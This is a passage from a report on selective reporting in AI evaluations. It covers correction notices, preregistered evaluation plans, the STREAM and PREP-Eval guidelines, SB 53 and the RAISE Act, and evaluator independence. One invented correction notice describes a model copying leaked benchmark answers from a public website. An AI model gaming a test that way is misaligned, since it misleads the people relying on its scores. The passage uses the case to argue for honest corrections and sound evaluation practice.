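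For the eighth point, starting with the places people copy scores from makes more sense than sending mass e-mails, which made no detectable difference in DeVito and colleagues' experiment. The developer can correct its own launch post and notify the leaderboards and databases that list the result. Typing errors belong in a separate list, so that changes to results are easy to find.

A notice for an invented model might read:

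> **Correction, 12 March 2027, to the version of 2 March.** We reported that Model B solved 370 of 500 tasks (74.0%) on the search benchmark. The correct result is 355 (71.0%). A user pointed out that the answers to 15 tasks were on a public website, and we found in our logs that Model B had copied them. We counted these answers as wrong and did not rerun the tasks. Model A had copied six answers, so its score falls from 68.0% to 66.8%. We could not check our competitors' scores. Our statement that Model B had the highest published score was wrong, because a competitor has reported 72.0%. We have removed this statement from the card and the launch post, and have notified the two leaderboards that list the result. The previous version of the card is linked below.

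The correction in this example lowers the score by only three points, but Model B no longer ranks first. If the developer had just replaced 74.0% with 71.0% in the table, most readers of the launch post would have kept believing that Model B ranked first.

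## Advance plans and disclosure rules for AI evaluations

A correction can only change a published result. To find out what a developer left out, readers need either a plan dated before the test or a law that makes the developer disclose all its results. Clinical trials have both, and AI evaluations have begun to have weaker versions of them.

### Which clinical remedies carry over

| Clinical remedy | Nearest version for AI | Main difficulty |
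| --- | --- | --- |
| Prospective registration | A dated plan for the evaluation | The developer can run the test privately first |
| Reporting guideline | STREAM | It covers only the tests that a developer reports |
| Legal duty to post results | State laws on the most powerful models | They ask for summaries, and only about catastrophic risks |
| Data sharing | Publishing the questions and the model's answers | Later models may train on them, and some are dangerous |
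| Registered report | An outside evaluator's promise to publish whatever the result | The evaluator may need the developer's permission |

Registration is the hardest to carry over because AI tests are easy to repeat. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that another run can take seconds and cost pennies, and that abandoned runs usually leave no trace in the paper. To show how much this matters, Vaccaro tested in 2,430 ways whether an arbitrary number sways a model's estimates, as it does people's. The effect ranged from strong to absent to strongly reversed, depending on the model, the wording and other choices.

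The clinical rules fit uplift trials best because these trials randomly assign people to work with or without an AI model. STREAM does not cover such trials, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for them. Some deal with problems that drug trials rarely have, such as a developer updating the model halfway through.

Preregistration is still voluntary for other AI research. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI conferences and journals do not require it, and argues that they should.

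### What a plan would fix in advance

A plan for an AI evaluation should settle the choices that a developer could otherwise make after seeing the scores:

1. **Tasks:** the benchmark and its version, and any tasks the developer will leave out.
2. **Model:** the exact version, or a rule for choosing it, and whether its safeguards will be active.
3. **Harness:** the prompts, tools, effort setting and token budget.
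4. **Runs:** the number of attempts at each task, and whether the average or the best will count.
5. **Scoring:** who or what grades the answers, and how to treat refusals, crashes and leaked answers.
6. **Decision:** the result that would change the conclusion.

The developer then deposits the plan with a public registry or a trusted third party before the test starts. Afterwards it reports every planned result and explains any departure from the plan. For an invented model, the plan might read:

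> **Plan for Model C, deposited 4 May 2027.** We will test the version we intend to release, without its safeguards, on all 40 challenges in version 2 of the hacking benchmark. The attached file specifies the harness and the token budget. The model will get ten attempts at each challenge, and we will count a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. We will repeat attempts that crash. If the model solves 12 or more challenges, we will not release it without stronger safeguards. We have already tried five of the challenges on an earlier version, which solved one. We will publish the result whatever it is.

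The sentence about attempts matters most here. Suppose Model C has a 5% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt. With one attempt per challenge, it will solve about two of the 40, far below the limit. With ten, its chance of solving each one rises to 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, so it will solve about 16 and exceed the limit. A developer that had not fixed the number of attempts in advance could report the one-attempt result and release the model.

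Three AI papers from 2026 illustrate why it also matters where the plan is kept. One of them, *The norm, not the labels*, compares models for calculating stress in materials. Its plans were in a public repository before the runs that decided its claims, and they made either outcome publishable. The software also blocked any run whose settings did not match the registered hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file is edited.

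By contrast, *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) kept its plan in a private repository and published only the hash. A reader who obtains the plan can check that it is the same file, but has no independent evidence of when it was written. The plan for *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a study of AI housing advice, was never registered. The paper acknowledges this and says readers have to rely on the repository's own history, which gives an outsider much less to check than a registry entry would.

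### PREP-Eval and STREAM

The fullest procedure for planning an AI evaluation comes from Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*. Two of the ten authors work at the European Commission's AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity. The protocol has six phases:

| Phase | What the evaluators do |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Goals | State the purpose of the evaluation and what would count as success |
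| 2. Design | Choose the tests, justify the choice and specify the analysis |
| 3. Plan | Write a project plan and preregister it |
| 4. Data collection | Try out the setup, then run the full test |
| 5. Analysis | Carry out the planned analysis, then examine anything unexpected |
| 6. Conclusions | Write the report, explain departures from the plan and file both together |

Under Phase 2, evaluators would have to justify their choice of tests before they know the scores, which would fill a gap that the STREAM audit could not address. Carro and colleagues note that recent system cards from the largest developers give very little information about why the developers included some benchmarks or whether they ran others.

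The protocol has no track record yet. In five of its six worked examples, the researchers applied it retrospectively to existing studies, and the sixth is hypothetical. These examples can show that the forms are usable, but not that filling them in reduces selective reporting. Carro and colleagues aim the protocol mainly at small and medium-sized teams, and doubt that it covers everything a large developer has to do for a leading model.

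STREAM asks for less. Under its criterion on falsification, a developer should at least state which results would have significantly changed its conclusion. For full credit, the developer must also state whether it registered this interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. If this requirement is read literally, a developer could get full credit even if it states that it registered nothing.

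McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the criterion with an invented developer that sent its conditions to the British and American AI institutes before testing. It would raise its risk rating if at least three of these five things happened:

- The model beat the average human expert on two or more chemical or biological benchmarks.
- Access to the model raised novices' success by at least 30 percentage points.
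- Testers got around its safeguards in at least 40% of attempts.
- The threat increased greatly in at least four internal test scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel called for stronger safeguards.

Such a rule would have made it harder for a developer to dismiss a high score as a flaw in the test. It still leaves the developer free to choose the benchmarks and the experts. Reuel and colleagues also propose that evaluators record the score they expect before the run, which would show when a developer was surprised by a result and then changed its interpretation.

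### A plan for a model that does not exist yet

Scientists increasingly use language models as measuring instruments, for example to sort texts into categories. They can p-hack by rewording the instructions until the model gives the answer they want. Ordinary preregistration cannot rule this out, because they could have tried different wordings on the model before writing the plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers register their analysis, then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards.

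Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two questions with known answers. In one, models had to identify which of 100 peer reviews AI had written. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the researchers assumed AI had written none of them. In the other, models read 100 people's food diaries for two consecutive days and picked the day on which each person consumed fewer calories. The answer should be the second day about half the time.

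The researchers first tried 11 configurations, which differed in instructions and settings, on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered their plan, including a rule for which future models would qualify. xAI's Grok 4.20, released six days later, was the first to qualify, and five more had qualified by late May. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model called at least 3% of the reviews AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the diaries.

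| Test | Successful hacks | Failed on the next model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| Registered test on Grok 4.20 (included above) | 7 | 6 (86%) |

The diary result is less impressive than it looks, because most of the hacks seem to have been luck. With 100 diaries and a true rate of 50%, chance alone gives 53 or more about 31% of the time. In the paper's full results, 44 of the 184 usable diary scores (24%) reached the threshold. After a successful hack, the next model's score reached it in 12 of 44 cases (27%), so a hacked configuration was hardly more likely than any other to work on the next model. Repeating the test on the same model with new diaries might have exposed these hacks just as well.

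The peer reviews are better evidence. Only 12% of all scores reached the threshold, but 26% of those that followed a successful hack did, so some configurations had a lasting effect. Changing the model still stopped most of them.

The registered test departed from its plan in one way, which is disclosed in a footnote. Its seven hacks came from GPT-5.4, which the plan had not listed among the earlier models. Starting from GPT-5.3 instead would have given five hacks, all of which failed on Grok 4.20, so the departure did not make the result look better.

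Waiting for a new model is a small burden at the current pace of releases. Someone who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited an average of 14.5 days. The method also detected real differences in the diaries about as well as a repeat with the same model did.

Registering tests in advance would suit independent evaluators better than developers, who can test their next model privately long before anyone else sees it. An evaluator could register a test now and run it on each developer's next release. The questions would have to stay private, or developers could train their models on them.

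### Objections and replies

Developers often change a model or its test settings in the last few days before a launch. A plan can allow for this by naming a rule instead of a version, as Thomas and colleagues did, and by requiring a new run if the model changes. A new run is practical for a benchmark that takes an hour, but not for an uplift trial that takes weeks. After a long trial, the developer can instead publish the result for the version it tested and explain what has changed since. Carro and colleagues accept departures from the plan if the evaluators explain them, but concede that their protocol does not suit very short timelines. This is a serious limitation because many launches are rushed. STREAM asks developers to state how long their staff had to consider the results before release, which would at least let readers see when that time was short.

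Preregistration doesn't limit what developers can test. New benchmarks appear constantly, and a plan from May can't include one released in June, but the developer can still run it and label it as an addition. Vaccaro's template, like CONSORT, allows unplanned analyses as long as readers can tell them apart from the planned ones.

A public plan could reveal dangerous material, such as the steps towards a biological weapon that a test covers. Some registries let researchers keep a plan hidden until they choose to release it, and a developer could also publish a hash of its plan on the day it writes it. Both methods prove the plan's date without revealing its content. But a developer could deposit several hidden plans and later reveal only the one that fits its results. A third party that holds all the plans can prevent this, so for dangerous capabilities, depositing plans with a government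 institute is better than publishing an anonymous hash.

The hardest objection to answer is that a developer can run the test privately, see the result and then write the plan. Carro and colleagues call this "post-registration" and propose letting outsiders comment on the plan and ask for changes, which could make the private results useless. This works only if the changes are large enough to affect the scores. Vaccaro would require researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they had already tried. A developer could lie about this, but lying would be riskier than leaving something out, especially where the law forbids misleading statements.

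Developers have a much harder time doing private trial runs when someone else holds the test questions. ARC Prize keeps its official test set hidden and runs the official tests itself, so it knows how many times it has tested each model. It could publish that number with the score. The same disclosure would have helped readers of Chatbot Arena.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The law applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Its stricter rules cover those with annual revenue above $500 million.

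A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. It can put these summaries in a system card. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It covers only certain kinds of incident, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control.

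The summary should therefore include an unfavourable result from one of these assessments. But the developer writes the summary, and these provisions do not require it to list every test or run. They also do not cover ordinary benchmarks of coding or mathematics, so a developer can still leave its worst scores out of a launch table.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. A developer that reported five reassuring tests in a system card and concealed an alarming sixth might break this rule. The rule makes an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Late amendments added this exception and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill.

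The prohibition could also encourage silence. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that a company's safest course is to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. That may be right for interviews and blog posts, but silence is less of a problem for system cards, because large developers have to publish the summaries anyway.

The closest thing to prespecification in SB 53 is its requirement that large developers describe, in a framework, how they define and assess their danger thresholds. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. If it raised a threshold after seeing a bad result, it would have to disclose the change, though possibly not until after the model's release.

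Developers may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security. They must describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why. They must also keep the full version for five years, and an investigator could later compare it with the redacted one.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody can have enforced it yet. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and that this version is closer to California's law than the first was. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle danger thresholds, among other things. According to the law firm Davis Polk, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, and large developers must include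 more in theirs.

The first version of the New York law would have dealt with selective reporting more directly because it prohibited misleading omissions as well as misleading statements, according to the National Law Review. The legislature then repealed and replaced that text. Large developers now face civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to a later New York State Senate bill. These penalties apply to prohibited statements and to missing documents.

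New York also has a fine of $1,000 a day for leaving false information uncorrected in a disclosure statement that large developers must file with a state office (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, 2026). The fine does not apply to evaluation reports, but a similar rule for system cards would give developers a reason to correct them promptly.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is voluntary, but Carro and colleagues explain that developers who sign it must run state-of-the-art evaluations of the serious risks it covers. The developers send a model report describing their assessment to the European Commission's AI Office before they put the model on the market. They have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The regulator may therefore see an unfavourable result that the public does not,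 much as the FDA held the full antidepressant results while doctors saw only those published in journals.

None of the three requires a developer to publish all its results.

### Official guidance

Governments have also issued advice that developers don't have to follow. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, ISED, the Canadian government department that runs the country's AI safety institute, asks evaluators to publish each test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the margin of error and any conflicts of interest.

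ISED distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can see more sensitive details, and the developer may need a full account of the weaknesses found. Evaluators could disclose their advance plans at the same three levels. ISED also recommends keeping a large part of each test set private, preferably with an impartial third party.

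Like STREAM, the guidance does not ask evaluators to list the tests they left out. It also does not ask them to register a plan. ISED says its advice is consistent with NIST 800-2, the US standards agency's guidance on automated evaluations, and recommends a report template from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Who pays the evaluators, and who may publish

An independent evaluator has less reason than a developer to hide a bad score, unless it depends on the developer for money or access. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) checked whether 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 disclosed such ties. Disclosure on each topic was scored from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 0.15 on how the evaluators were chosen and paid, and 0.35 on the access and resources they had.

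Outside evaluators did no better than developers on the first topic. The sample included seven reports from Apollo Research, METR and the British AI institute, and all seven scored zero. Staufer and colleagues scored only what the reports disclosed, so a zero doesn't mean that anyone had paid for a favourable result. A sentence about funding would have raised the score.

Some testers take money from the companies whose models they test. ARC Prize has announced donations from five AI developers and states that the donations do not affect its scoring. All five have agreed to its standard testing policy, and a panel of outside academics audits the process. These safeguards are useful, especially because ARC Prize publishes the policy. Donors could still stop giving after a bad result, so funding from a government or from a pool that no single developer controls would be safer.

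An outside evaluator's right to publish matters as much as its funding. Anyone can test a public model and report the score, but tests before release or without safeguards need the developer's cooperation. If the developer can veto publication, readers will see only the outside evaluations it likes, and these will look more trustworthy than the developer's own. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise to what extent outside evaluators were involved, but its disclosure rules do not give those evaluators a right to publish their findings.

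Before the test, the developer and the evaluator could agree in their contract that the evaluator will publish the result, whatever it is, by a fixed date. The developer could ask the evaluator to remove dangerous details or trade secrets, but not scores or conclusions. If they disagreed about a redaction, a government institute could decide. The evaluator would publish these terms with its plan, so that readers would know to expect a report and could ask about it if none appeared.
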